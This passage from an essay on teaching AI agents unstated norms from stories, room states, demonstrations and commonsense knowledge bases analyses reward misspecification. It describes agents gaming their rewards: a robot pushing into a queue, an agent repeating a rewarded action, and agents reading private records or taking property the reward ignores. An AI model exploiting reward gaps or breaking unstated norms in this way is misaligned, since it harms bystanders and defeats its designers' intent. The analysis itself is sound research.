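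Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be important, and several later papers took this up. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had the agent ask the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions whose answers would be most informative. The agent did substantially better in test environments than one that used the original method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), the agent asks questions and, while it is still learning, also avoids actions whose reward varies a lot between candidates. These methods reduce hand-specification but don't remove it. The designer can answer a question about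 pushing in only if pushing in is possible in the environments the questions cover.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, applied the same principle to agents built on language models. They wrote 64 software and research tasks with instructions that left out some requirements, all of which an agent could discover from the project. In their main example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that tries the payment again. The logs show that the first payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry charges the customer twice. The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 points lower with partial instructions than with full ones. Prompting the models to treat the instruction as evidence raised their scores by 16 to 34 points compared with following it literally, but they still did worse than with full instructions.

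Those agents at least had a log to consult. The robot in the pharmacy needs some comparable record of what people mind.

### Reading preferences from the state of the room

An agent's surroundings may also record people's preferences. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. The paper connects this with the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which is that a description of an action has to cover everything that stays the same as well as what changes. Rewards have a similar gap because they describe the task but leave out most of what the agent shouldn't disturb.

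In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. Suppose she has crossed the room five times, and that someone who didn't care about vases would have a 60 percent chance of breaking it on each crossing. If Alice didn't care, the vase would have had about a 1 percent chance (0.4⁵) of surviving. If she does care, we would expect it to survive, so the intact vase is strong evidence that she cares.

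The program does this for every feature of the room at once. It considers each possible history, meaning a sequence of states and actions that could have led to the room as the robot finds it. For a given set of weights θ on the features, it calculates how likely Alice would have been to act out each history. It assumes that she nearly always picks an action that is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when they are about equally good. Adding up the histories gives the probability of the room:

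P(room | θ) = sum of P(history | θ) over all histories that end in this room

The program then adjusts θ to make this probability as high as it can. The resulting reward would usually lead the robot to leave things as they are, so Shah and colleagues add it to the reward for the task, multiplied by a number λ.

They compared this with relative reachability, following the task reward alone, and penalising any change in the room's features. The table shows which agents behaved as intended.

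| Test | Task reward alone | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to harvest, with no task stated | No | No | No | Yes |
| Toy train that needs a battery, which the task omits | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

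In the moving-train test, the agent with the penalty for change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. The inference method did well until the last test, in which Alice had no reason to go near the distant vase, so the unbroken vase wasn't evidence of her preferences. The method gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked over the vase. When Shah and colleagues didn't give the method Alice's starting point, it included histories in which she might have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it.

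An intact vase on a busy route is more informative than zero mentions in text, because it shows that people have avoided the vase. But this inference works only for behaviour that leaves a trace. Shah and colleagues note that the room would look much the same whether or not Alice minded walking on the carpet, so it provides little evidence of her preference.

Pushing in is more like walking on the carpet than breaking the vase, because the pharmacy looks the same in the morning whether yesterday's customers took turns or pushed their way to the counter. A rope barrier or a sign on the floor would be a clue. So would a line of people, since customers who didn't mind pushing in would probably be crowding around the pharmacist. But reading someone else's prescription leaves nothing to see, so the robot would treat it like the distant vase.

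Even where there are clues to people's preferences, the problem of how much weight to give those preferences remains. Shah and colleagues tuned λ, which sets the balance between the task and the inferred preferences, for every method they compared. If λ is too large, the robot breaks the vase even though it correctly inferred that Alice wants it intact, just as the pharmacy robot pushes in despite a penalty of 1.

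The original program had to consider every possible history, which is feasible only in very small environments. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues trained neural networks to simulate backwards from the observed state to likely earlier ones. They tested this on simulated bodies with moving joints. From a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance the cheetah fairly well, though it sometimes fell over.

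A simpler method, which rewards the agent for resembling the snapshot and ignores the past, was sometimes better. At running backwards, it scored 12,443 from one snapshot, compared with 5,730 for the full program and 13,361 for an agent trained on the true reward. But it didn't come close to balancing. These experiments tested skills, not prohibitions. Lindner and colleagues also repeated the tests with vases and trains. The new program behaved as intended wherever the original had, but the researchers had to supply the relevant features themselves.

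They point out that a messy room doesn't show how clean its owner would like it to be if the owner has been too busy to clean it. They also note that the program assumes one person arranged everything, whereas in real places many people act at once and constrain one another. This is a serious limitation for learning social norms. A customer may stand in line because she thinks it is fair or because the others would complain if she didn't, and a model of one person acting alone can't represent the second reason.

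### What trial and error can recover

The robot can learn from the same rewards to walk to the counter, even if no teller mentions it. At first it wanders around the shop, losing 1 with every action, until it happens to reach the counter and hands over the prescription for a reward of 2. It learns that being at the counter is worth 2. Being one step away is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and being two steps away is worth −0.28. With more attempts, these values spread back across the shop to the door, and the robot learns to walk straight to the counter.

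The robot learns to push in through the same process. Trying both pushing in and waiting many times improves its estimates of the reward for each, and makes it clearer that pushing in earns more reward. Longer training or a more accurate simulation would only confirm this. The other customers lose time and get annoyed, but neither affects the reward, so nothing the robot experiences counts against pushing in.

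Small simulations support both parts of this argument. In Harrison and colleagues' simulated bank robbery, the agent learned that the teller should take the money from the till, even when the program had failed to match that action to any event in the stories. In the room with the vase, the agent with only the task reward walked over the vase even though it had a complete model of its environment.

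However, an agent can also miss steps, because trial and error recovers a step only when the agent can't earn the reward without it. In the test with the battery, the toy train stopped unless the robot brought it a new battery, but the task reward covered only reaching the door, so the agent with that reward let the train stop. At the pharmacy, checking that the bag has Sam's sister's name on it is an ordinary step, but if the robot earns its reward for bringing home any bag, checking only lowers its total reward by 1.

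It can also recover a prohibition if the environment enforces it. Suppose the pharmacist sometimes sends a robot that pushes in back to its place, with three turns still to wait. If she does this with probability p, pushing in is worth about 0.8 − 2.93p, and waiting becomes better once p is above roughly 0.7. If she sent the robot back only half the time, it would still push in. In a simulation, she objects only if a programmer has written that behaviour, which is another form of hand-specification. Nobody enforces the rule against reading other people's prescriptions if nobody notices the robot breaking it.

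An agent can learn a step or prohibition that a story leaves out only if getting it wrong reduces its reward enough. Most mundane steps meet this condition because an errand fails without them, but an agent can complete an errand while breaking many unstated norms.

A similar split appears in agents built on language models, although they don't learn the task from a reward in this way. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing information, reports that unclear goals made agents less likely to complete the work, while unclear constraints made them less likely to comply. The agents seldom asked for clarification when constraints were unclear. One possible reason is that not knowing what to produce makes the work itself difficult, whereas an agent can open records that are off limits and finish the job without ever learning that they were.

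### Reading silence as a prohibition

Perhaps the robot should avoid whatever the stories don't mention. If a hundred people describe a trip to the pharmacy and none of them pushes into the queue, that looks like good evidence that people don't do it.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) develops a version of this idea for agents that learn by watching people. Its method starts with a description of the task and calculates how likely people would be to behave as they did. It then looks for the prohibitions that would make their behaviour most likely. If every customer walks the long way around a counter instead of through its open gate, a rule against using the gate explains this better than coincidence does.

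But a story, unlike a demonstration, leaves out some of what the person did. None of the hundred tellers mentions pushing in, and perhaps none mentions walking to the counter either. Suppose every unmentioned action carries a penalty of 2.05, just enough to deter pushing in, on top of the usual penalty of 1. The last step up to the counter is then worth −3.05 + 0.9 × 2 = −1.25. If the robot can stay at home without a penalty, it will. If staying at home isn't in the stories either, and carries the same total penalty of 3.05 per turn as everything else, the robot will push in, because that completes the errand in the fewest actions.

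Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in worst-case planning, which would keep their robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as from lava. With the same planning, a robot that has only read stories would also avoid the handle of the pharmacy door, which is as unfamiliar to it as the gold.

A designer could make an exception for any unmentioned action that the errand requires. This would allow the robot to open the door and walk to the counter. It wouldn't settle whether to wait or push, because the robot can complete the errand either way. It would also permit too much, such as breaking a window if the pharmacy has closed for the night and the robot has no other way to get the medicine.

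Demonstrations would separate these cases better, since they show people opening doors and not breaking windows when they buy medicine. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) uses them to learn which behaviour an agent should avoid even though nobody has explicitly prohibited it. The constraints can be soft, so the agent may occasionally break them. But demonstrations require somebody to perform the task, which using stories was meant to avoid.

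Demonstrations could also help set the weight. If customers regularly wait ten turns when they could push in, and they place the same values on time and medicine as those in the robot's reward, then their penalty for pushing in must be at least 6.62. This figure can't be inferred from Sam's story, because "He waited in line" could describe a wait of two turns or ten.

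## Experiments with agents trained on stories

The pharmacy robot's habit of pushing in came from a short calculation. Researchers at Georgia Tech have also trained working agents on stories, using Quixote in 2016 and Story Shaping in 2023. Agents trained with either system acted more like the people in the stories than agents with only a task reward did. But the researchers did not test how the agents behave in situations the stories don't mention, and the way each system turns text into a reward gives some reason to doubt that they would behave well.

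### From sixty robberies to a reward

Quixote learns from many accounts of the same event. Harrison and colleagues used 60 short descriptions of a bank robbery, which Boyang Li and others had collected for *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013). Paid online workers wrote them in simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns, and named the robber John and the bank clerk Sally. In the story the paper prints, John shows Sally his gun and demands the money, she hands it over, he leaves, and the police catch him.

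A program groups the sentences with similar meanings into plot events and discards any that don't fit into a group. It then works out which events come before others and draws up a plot graph, a kind of flow chart in which some events are optional and some rule others out. The graph for the robbery allowed about 350,000 versions of the story, most of which differed only in the order of events.

The next stage is grounding. Each action in the agent's simulated world has a short English label, and Quixote compares the labels with the plot events. It represents every word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, which is similar for words that people use in similar ways. Adding up the vectors of the words gives one vector for each sentence and one for each label. The similarity between a plot event E and an action A is then

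sim(E, A) = [cos(e₁, A) + cos(e₂, A) + … + cos(eₙ, A)] / n

where e₁ to eₙ are the sentences in the event. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If an event has two sentences that score 0.92 and 0.72 against an action, the similarity is 0.82. Quixote treats the action as a match if the similarity is above a threshold that the researchers choose, and it deletes any event that has no match from every plot.

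The remaining plots form a trajectory tree, in which each path from the root to a tip is one accepted version of the robbery. The agent tracks its place in the tree as it acts. An action that advances it to the next event earns twice the similarity (1.64 in this example), and every other action earns −1. Without the tree, an agent rewarded for entering the bank could collect the reward forever by walking in and out of the door.

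Making the size of the reward depend on the similarity is odd. Suppose "he paid for the medicine" closely resembles the label "pay for medicine", while "he waited his turn" only loosely resembles "stand in line". Paying then earns more reward than waiting because of the wording, although nobody has judged that paying matters more.

Adding up word vectors also ignores word order, so "Sally gave John the money" and "John gave Sally the money" get the same vector. A sentence about something John didn't do would probably be misleading, because "John did not shoot Sally" contains nearly the same words as a label for John shooting Sally, and their vectors should be very similar. If enough storytellers had written such a sentence, Quixote might well have rewarded John for shooting her. Harrison and colleagues don't report such a case, and few of the workers are likely to have written a sentence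 like that, given Grice's maxim.

### What the agent learned in Robbery World

The simulation, Robbery World, has two locations, inside and outside the bank, and 97 actions, such as opening the cash register, pulling out a gun and calling the police. A single learned policy chooses the actions of John, Sally and the police. A run ends when John leaves with the money or dies, or when the police arrest him.

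Harrison and colleagues first trained agents without stories. One earned a reward for ending the run, so it had the police arrive and arrest John before he took anything. Another earned a reward if John left with the money. It had John walk in, open the register himself, take the money and walk out without interacting with Sally.

They then trained an agent with the stories, matching events to actions by hand, and it acted out one of the plots. Harrison and colleagues call a policy consistent if the events it completes correspond to a plot in the training set. Every agent trained on the stories met that standard, including those that relied on automatic matching.

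| Similarity threshold | Plots remaining | Nodes in the tree | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Acted out a robbery without any police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Behaved much as it did with hand-chosen matches |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Had John show Sally his gun again and again |

At a threshold of 0.8, the program deletes most of what the storytellers wrote. The tree for all three remaining plots has 11 nodes, fewer than the 12 sentences in the one story that the paper prints, which mentions the police three times. The program failed to match the events involving the police to any of their actions and deleted those events, leaving the agent with a robbery in which nobody comes to arrest John.

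At 0.7, the program still missed the police arriving and Sally taking the money from the register, but the agent recovered both steps by trial and error.

Lowering the threshold to 0.6 restored many events but also let in false matches. For example, "John sees Sally" has no sensible equivalent among the 97 actions, but the program matched it to one. The program also matched many events to John showing his gun, so he could earn several rewards by repeating that action. The tree didn't prevent this because each repetition counted as a new event.

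Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that most people would find this behaviour unnatural, even though it is technically consistent. Consistency depends only on the plot events the agent completes, not on what it does between them. John could shoot Sally after she had handed over the money and still be consistent, so long as the remaining events didn't need her. The penalty of 1 per action discourages a pointless shooting, but not one that saves him two other actions. Harrison and colleagues present the agent's freedom to depart from the stories as an advantage because it lets the agent reach its goal more efficiently, but in the pharmacy the same freedom lets the robot jump the queue.

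### Whether pooling stories fills the gaps

Storytellers don't all skip the same steps, so combining their stories should give a fuller account than any single story. Harrison and colleagues rely on this when they claim that Quixote's cleaning stage fills in gaps.

An earlier version of the method, which Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012) describe in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, provides a way to check. They wanted to avoid writing out social knowledge by hand, because other researchers had needed 87 rules for a simple restaurant and over 5,000 for a game about a school prom. They also worried that text written for human readers leaves out the central events of familiar situations. So they paid workers about 60 cents a story for 30 accounts of a visit to a fast-food restaurant and 68 of a date at the movies. They then combined each set into a script, a chart of the usual events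 and their order.

The paper prints excerpts from two restaurant stories. In one, John stands in line, orders, waits for his food, sits down and eats. In the other, Mary looks at the menu, orders a burger, finds a seat and eats it. Neither of them pays in these excerpts, but the combined script includes paying for the food, so other workers must have mentioned it. The script also includes waiting in line, which Mary's story leaves out, and clearing away the trash, which is also a courtesy.

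Pooling therefore helps with mundane steps and with norms that people follow by doing something, but it doesn't appear to help with prohibitions. All 19 events in the restaurant script are things a customer does. The script for the date has about 33 events, including holding hands, using the bathroom and one called "talk", but none for keeping quiet during the film or silencing a phone. A few of the 68 workers may have mentioned these things, but not enough for the program to include an event.

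The program also loses some of what the workers did write. Li and colleagues set it to form a group only when it found a dense cluster of similar sentences, which left many out. They compared its groups with groups they had made by hand and measured recall, which is roughly how much of the correct grouping it recovered. Recall was 69 percent for the restaurant stories and 59 percent for the date, where the language was more varied. A later stage drops events too rare for the program to place in order. More than 20 of the 56 events in the hand-made groups for the date are missing from the script.

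Discarding sentences that only one person wrote can filter out mistakes and jokes, but it also discards any rule of conduct that only one person thought to mention, because the program can't tell the difference. Collecting more stories would help if different people left out different rules. However, the maxim of quantity gives every storyteller the same reason to leave out obvious prohibitions, so additional stories are likely to have the same gap.

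A plot graph could also help a program fill in what is missing from a story it reads later. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Purdy and Riedl (2016) used plot graphs to draw inferences from stories much faster than an alternative system, without a significant loss of accuracy. But a graph can supply an event missing from one story only if enough of the other stories mention it.

The agent can't determine why its reward lacks guidance about something. The reason matters for fixing the gap, because collecting more stories solves only part of the problem.

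| Reason for the gap | Example | Would more stories help? |
|---|---|---|
| Storytellers think it is too obvious to mention | Sam doesn't read other customers' prescriptions | Probably not |
| Too few storytellers mention it | A small courtesy that only one worker describes | Yes, if some of the new ones mention it |
| The agent's world has no such action | John's conviction, since Robbery World has no court | No |
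| The program misses the match | The police arrive | No, but better matching would |

The last two rows are failures of grounding. The experiment with hand-chosen matches shows how well Quixote works when a person does the matching, and today's language models would probably get closer to that result than word vectors did. Even perfect matching would not change the first row, because there would be no sentence about the prescriptions to match.

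### Preferring not to steal

Riedl told the Guardian in February 2016 that Quixote "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories, and had not learned the lesson "do not steal" (quoted in Slashdot's *Robots Could Learn Human Values By Reading Stories, Research Suggests*, 2016). He was talking about the errand to fetch medicine, not the bank robbery.

Suppose it starts to rain on the way home from the pharmacy, and a café has a stand of customers' umbrellas outside. A robot that had learned not to steal would leave them alone. Quixote's robot gets a reward for paying at the point in the errand where customers pay for medicine, but that reward doesn't apply to umbrellas. Taking an umbrella carries a penalty of 1, like any other unmentioned action, so the robot takes one if it would otherwise have to wait for the rain to stop.

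The same method taught an agent to rob a bank, because the 60 stories were about a bank robbery. That is the right result for a video game character, which is the use Harrison and colleagues had in mind. But it means the agent's preference about stealing depends on which stories the researchers give it.

Georgia Tech's announcement said Riedl thought the technique was best for robots with a limited purpose, and only a "primitive first step" toward general moral reasoning. A limited purpose should help, because a robot that does only one errand will meet fewer situations that the stories don't mention. He also told the radio programme Science Friday that he hoped one day to give a computer the stories of an entire culture and have it work out the values in them. Such a collection might well include someone stealing an umbrella, but most of it would be written for readers who already know how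 to behave. Li and colleagues paid for their stories to avoid the omissions in that kind of writing.

### One story instead of sixty

Story Shaping needs only one story. Peng and colleagues tested it in text games, in which the agent reads a description of its surroundings and types commands. In one game, *9:05*, the goal is to get to work. In its story, the narrator wakes up, has a Pop-Tart for breakfast, takes a shower and starts work.

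A program turns the story into a graph of facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes (You, DRINK, coffee) and (You, in, kitchen). During play, another program builds a similar graph of the game by answering questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?". When the agent adds a fact to the game graph that is also in the story graph, it earns a bonus. Its total reward at each step is

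r′ = r + α·rˢ + β·rᵉ

Here r is the game's own score. The story bonus rˢ is n × ρ, where n is the number of matching facts the agent has just added and ρ is a fixed amount for each. The exploration bonus rᵉ rewards the agent for expanding its knowledge of the game. α and β are the weights on the two bonuses.

The story graph doesn't record the order of events, so the agent has to find out by trial and error whether one event must come before another. The graph also contains only positive relations. If the narrator leaves a housemate's diary alone, there is no fact to record, and the agent receives no penalty for reading the diary.

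The exploration bonus might even encourage the agent to read the diary, because the bonus rewards new facts whether or not they appear in the story. Suppose α and ρ are 1 and β is 0.1. Eating the Pop-Tart would earn 1 for matching the story and 0.1 for a new fact, and opening the diary could earn 0.1 for a new fact. Peng and colleagues included the bonus to help the agent find more of the places and objects it might need, but in the pharmacy the bonus could also reward the agent for reading other customers' prescriptions.

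Peng and colleagues compared agents with and without a story in three everyday games, running each agent 20 times. Each kind of agent won every run of the first two games and 95 percent of runs of the third. In the table, the averages for the agent with the story come first.

| Game | Acts that score commonsense points | Steps taken | Commonsense score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* (get to work) | Eat the Pop-Tart, shower | 16.30 and 7.25 | 3.90 and 0.40 out of 4 |
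| *Shopping* (buy clothes) | Use a coupon, try the clothes on | 12.35 and 6.30 | 3.70 and 0.90 out of 4 |
| *See Doctor* (get medicine) | Drink water, shower, see the doctor, get a prescription | 19.15 and 14.30 | 6.70 and 0.70 out of 8 |

*See Doctor* resembles Riedl's pharmacy. The agent without a story usually got the medicine without seeing a doctor or getting a prescription, while the agent with the story usually did most of what the narrator did.

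The high scores in the last column measure something narrow. The main text defines the commonsense score as the total intrinsic reward (the reward given on top of the game's score) that the agent collects during a test, so the agent is tested on the same reward it was trained on. In the appendices, the researchers instead assign 2 points to each act in the second column, which fits the maximum scores of 4, 4 and 8. The discrepancy matters little, because each game's story names every act that scores points. The shopping story, for instance, consists of getting a coupon, trying on the clothes and buying them.

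The agents learned to do what their reward favoured. Changing clothes before work would have been a better test of common sense, because *9:05* lets the player do it, but the story doesn't mention clothes and the agent gets no points for changing them.

Peng and colleagues also recruited 30 people to read pairs of transcripts and choose which agent showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms. Going by the published percentages, 7 of 11 raters for *9:05* chose the agent with the story, 1 chose the agent without it, and the rest saw no difference. In *Shopping*, 8 of 12 chose the agent with the story and 1 chose the other. In *See Doctor*, the figures were 7 and 3 out of 13, a difference that was not statistically significant. Raters split more evenly on which agent's actions were easier to understand, and some preferred the agent without a story because its route was shorter.

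These ratings are better evidence than the scores, because the raters weren't checking the agents against a list of acts. They suggest that a single story can make an agent seem noticeably more human. But the raters compared the agents on the extra things one of them did because of the story, not on anything the story left out.

Another test used stories about four characters in a fantasy game: a thief, an adventurer, a bum and a thug. The thug's story ends with him killing a watchmaker. Readers tried to pick out the agent trained on a given character's story, and they succeeded 73 percent of the time for the thug and 58 to 65 percent for the others. As with Quixote, the agent learns whatever behaviour the story contains.

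Peng and colleagues then asked ChatGPT, in January 2023, to write stories from a description of each game. The stories mentioned things the games didn't contain, such as a directory of shops, but the agents still finished every game because an item that doesn't exist never earns a bonus. Another 34 people compared these agents with agents that had no story. In *9:05*, 71 percent of raters preferred the agent with the story and 14 percent preferred the one without. In *Shopping*, the split was 63 percent to 25 percent. The published results also include an agent trained on a ChatGPT story about a thug, but according to an appendix, ChatGPT wouldn't write one, so it isn't clear where that result came from.

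Some of ChatGPT's stories include steps that the human story for *9:05* skipped, such as checking for keys and brushing one's teeth. One story also advises the thief to stay out of the dungeon and a magician's workshop because of the danger and the possible consequences of stealing there. Story Shaping has no good way to use this advice. At best, the program might record a fact such as (You, AVOID, dungeon), but an agent doesn't avoid a dungeon by typing a command, so it would probably never earn the bonus. The warning would have been lost in grounding even though the storyteller stated it.

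### Learning from ordinary behaviour instead

Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin, in their 2017 paper on ethics shaping, object that stories may be too sketchy to teach driving. They propose using records of people going about their own business, even if those people aren't doing the agent's task. To train a shopping robot, for example, researchers could record people wandering around a commercial district. The approach assumes that most people behave decently whatever they are doing.

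The program estimates how likely a person is to take each action in each state, then compares this with the agent's own probabilities. The agent gets a penalty if it favours an action that people almost never take in that state, and a bonus if it neglects one that they nearly always take. Otherwise its reward stays the same. The size of the adjustment depends on how different the two sets of probabilities are and on constants that the designer chooses.

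Recordings of a pharmacy queue, like demonstrations, would show people waiting when they could have pushed in, so an agent should learn prohibitions better from recordings than from stories.

Wu and Lin tested the method in a room of 100 squares, with milk in the far corner and 16 babies in between, five of them crying. The robot received a reward of 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for any other move, with no penalty for walking over a baby. It could take any of 48,620 equally short routes to the milk. With the method, the robot walked over fewer of the quiet babies and comforted more of the crying ones, and it took about as long to learn as it did without the method. In two driving tests, the agent hit fewer injured cats and rescued more elderly people from traffic.

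However, Wu and Lin generated the human data with a program rather than collecting it from people. The program moved at random while following rules they had written, such as a 95 percent chance of stopping to comfort a crying baby nearby. Because the researchers specified the norms themselves, the tests don't show whether records of ordinary behaviour contain enough information to teach those norms to an agent.

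Wu and Lin's formula is also uninformative in a state where nobody has been recorded. If the robot can move in four directions, the formula gives each a probability of 25 percent, which is too high for a penalty and too low for a bonus. With the confidence setting that Wu and Lin used, a single recording of a person going left raises the probability of left to about 86 percent and lowers each of the others to about 4.5 percent. If the cut-off for "almost never" were 5 percent, the robot could then get a penalty for going any other way.

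More data doesn't entirely solve this, because the formula assumes that each state has only one best action. If 60 people go left and 40 go right, it treats going right as something people almost never do. A designer could probably fix this by estimating the probabilities differently. States that nobody visited would be harder to deal with, especially if the robot can reach them, for example with an arm long enough to reach behind the counter.

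### The situations these tests left out

Neither Quixote nor Story Shaping was tested on how it behaves in situations its stories don't mention. Harrison and colleagues checked whether the agent completed a plot it already had. Peng and colleagues counted acts from the story and asked people to compare transcripts.

A rater would probably have noticed an agent behaving badly in a transcript, but the everyday games may have offered few opportunities to behave badly. In an example from *Shopping*, even the agent without a story gives the staff money before it takes the clothes. It would have no reason to pay if it could win without paying, so the game probably doesn't allow theft. Robbery World does allow violence, but the same policy controls both Sally and John, so she has no interests of her own that he could ignore.

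A better test would be easy to build. A researcher could give the shopping agent the same story about a coupon and trying on clothes, then leave somebody's wallet on a bench in the changing room. The wallet could tempt the agent by holding enough money to save it a walk to the bank. The researcher would then compare how often agents with and without the story take the wallet. If the story makes no difference, the agent has learned how to buy clothes but nothing about other people's property. Repeating the test with stories that mention a lost wallet would show whether the agent could have learned the norm from a story at all.

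Some recent work combines stories and rewards for a different purpose. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) uses rewards to train language models to retell stories, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a model to judge the quality of stories so that it can guide another model's writing. The literature review in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a more direct successor to Quixote, in which the reward comes from a program that classifies text as normative or not. Such a program can classify taking the wallet even if no story mentions a wallet, but it needs a description of the act in words.

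## What commonsense knowledge bases contain and lack

Hardly anyone describing their breakfast mentions putting coffee in the filter, though nobody can make filter coffee without doing it. ATOMIC, a commonsense knowledge base, includes this step because researchers paid people to say what someone has to do before making coffee. Other researchers have collected rules of conduct in much the same way. If a robot could look up both the steps and the rules, it might not need the stories it learns from to include them, and its designer might not have to write any rules.

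### Everyday facts and steps

ConceptNet began with a project that collected everyday facts from the public. Each entry joins two words or phrases with one of 36 relations. For example, (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license) means that a person needs a licence to drive. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million entries, 18.1 million of them from Wiktionary, an online dictionary. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) found that 90 percent of the 3.4 million English entries in a later version are about categories or words, such as which words are synonyms.

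HasPrerequisite can express both physical prerequisites for driving, such as fuel, and legal ones, such as a licence, but it doesn't distinguish between them. A car will start without a licensed driver, so an agent that had found this out for itself might treat the licence entry as a mistake.

*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) covers events rather than words. It contains 877,108 entries about 24,313 common events, such as "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee". Paid workers gave X's reasons, what X had to do first, what X and other people might do or feel afterwards, and how they would describe X. Up to three workers answered each question, with up to four answers each. Other workers judged a sample and found 86.2 percent of it valid, and 82 percent of the entries on what X had to do first, which include many mundane steps.

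Hwang and colleagues expanded this collection into ATOMIC 2020, which has 1.33 million entries. They added about 172,000 entries from ConceptNet and asked workers how people use everyday objects and what could hinder an event. An allergy, for instance, could stop someone from adopting a cat. They also asked some workers for unusual but possible uses for objects, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat.

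To compare the accuracy of four knowledge bases, Hwang and colleagues took 3,000 random entries from each and had three workers rate every entry. One of them, TransOMCS, contains 18.48 million entries that a program extracted from web text, including Wikipedia, Yelp and Reddit.

| Knowledge base | Main method | Entries that most raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | Asking people | 91.3% |
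| ConceptNet (commonsense part) | Asking people, plus existing databases | 88.6% |
| ATOMIC | Asking people | 88.5% |
| TransOMCS | Extracting from text | 41.7% |

Asking people clearly gave more accurate entries than extracting them from text, although some of the errors in TransOMCS probably come from the extraction program rather than from what writers chose to report. Raters accepted an entry if they thought it was sometimes true, which is a fairly low standard. This is enough to guess what a person will do next, but an agent that has to follow a rule also needs to know when the rule holds.

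### Rules of conduct

None of these knowledge bases has a relation for marking an action as wrong. The closest is probably ATOMIC's question about how people would describe X, to which a worker could answer "rude". Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) asked for judgements directly in *Social Chemistry 101*. They showed workers a one-sentence description of a situation, and the workers wrote one to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind. Each rule judges an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

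The collection has 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations. Workers also labelled the rules and the actions in them, estimating how many people would agree, how good or bad the action was, whether it was legal, and how much pressure people would feel to do it or avoid it. They marked about 2 percent of the rules as confusing, vague or poor. This checks only how well the rules are written, and many people may still reject a clear rule.

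Rules of thumb can conflict even within one situation. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", one published rule is that it is unacceptable to injure a person, and another is that it is OK to want to take revenge. An agent that retrieved only the second rule would get poor guidance.

For *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction. They started with a behaviour in a particular setting, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asked workers when it would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting is unexpected from a dentist, or from a patient who is checking in. The conditions can include a person's role, age and other attributes, what else the person is doing, and features of the setting such as the time of day. NormBank has 155,423 norms, with an average of 2.63 conditions each.

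The conditions matter because norms don't always combine in an obvious way. It is usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, and it is usually fine to drink soda while working, but it is not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. An agent given only the first two facts would reach the wrong conclusion.

When Ziems and colleagues had other people check a sample of NormBank, a majority judged only 55 percent of the entries fully correct. They attribute some of the disagreement to the raters' different backgrounds. For example, one worker who knew of a Cambodian New Year tradition of honouring ancestors marked it as normal for Cambodians, while another who didn't know of it marked it as unexpected. An entry with three conditions also has more ways to be wrong than an entry such as "PersonX will feel good", so comparing this figure with ATOMIC's 86.2 percent would be unfair.

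A bigger problem for an agent is that Ziems and colleagues use "unexpected" both for behaviour that is forbidden or taboo and for behaviour that is merely very unlikely. One published entry lists growing tomatoes in a freezing garden without a greenhouse as unexpected. The tomatoes would die, but gardeners wouldn't disapprove of the attempt. An agent that avoided everything marked as unexpected would treat impractical and socially unacceptable behaviour alike, because the label doesn't distinguish them.

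### Asking makes the obvious worth saying

Sap and colleagues chose to ask crowd workers because of reporting bias. Grice's maxim of quantity suggests that this was the right choice, because someone who asks what X has to do before making coffee evidently wants to be told. The workers said that X needs to put the coffee in the filter. For "PersonX calls the police", they said that X needs to dial 911, which a crime report would hardly ever include.

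Forbes and colleagues went further and told workers to explain the basics as they would to a five-year-old. Romero and Razniewski found a similar advantage in picture books, though here the writers only had to imagine the child. Ziems and colleagues paid workers a bonus for every condition they added, which rewarded details that a listener would not normally need. The bonus may also have encouraged padding, which could explain part of why raters judged 81.7 percent of the workers' conditions relevant, compared with 97 percent of those from the best model trained on NormBank.

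People answering an open question still choose what to mention. Making coffee also requires finding the filter and being in the same room as the machine, but a worker with space for four answers will probably give the ones that seem most worth mentioning. This would be the maxim of quantity again, with a lower threshold for what is worth saying.

The instructions can also raise the threshold. Forbes and colleagues asked for rules that apply in many situations, and gave "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" as an example that was too specific. General rules suit a collection that other people will reuse, but a worker who followed this advice might also leave out a rule about other customers' prescription labels and write only that people should respect each other's privacy.

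NormBank's method comes closest to removing the choice of what to mention. A worker who is shown "read another customer's label" doesn't have to think of it or decide whether it is worth mentioning, but a person or program has to supply it first.

### Where the questions came from

Most of the situations in these resources came from text.

| Resource | Source of the situations |
|---|---|
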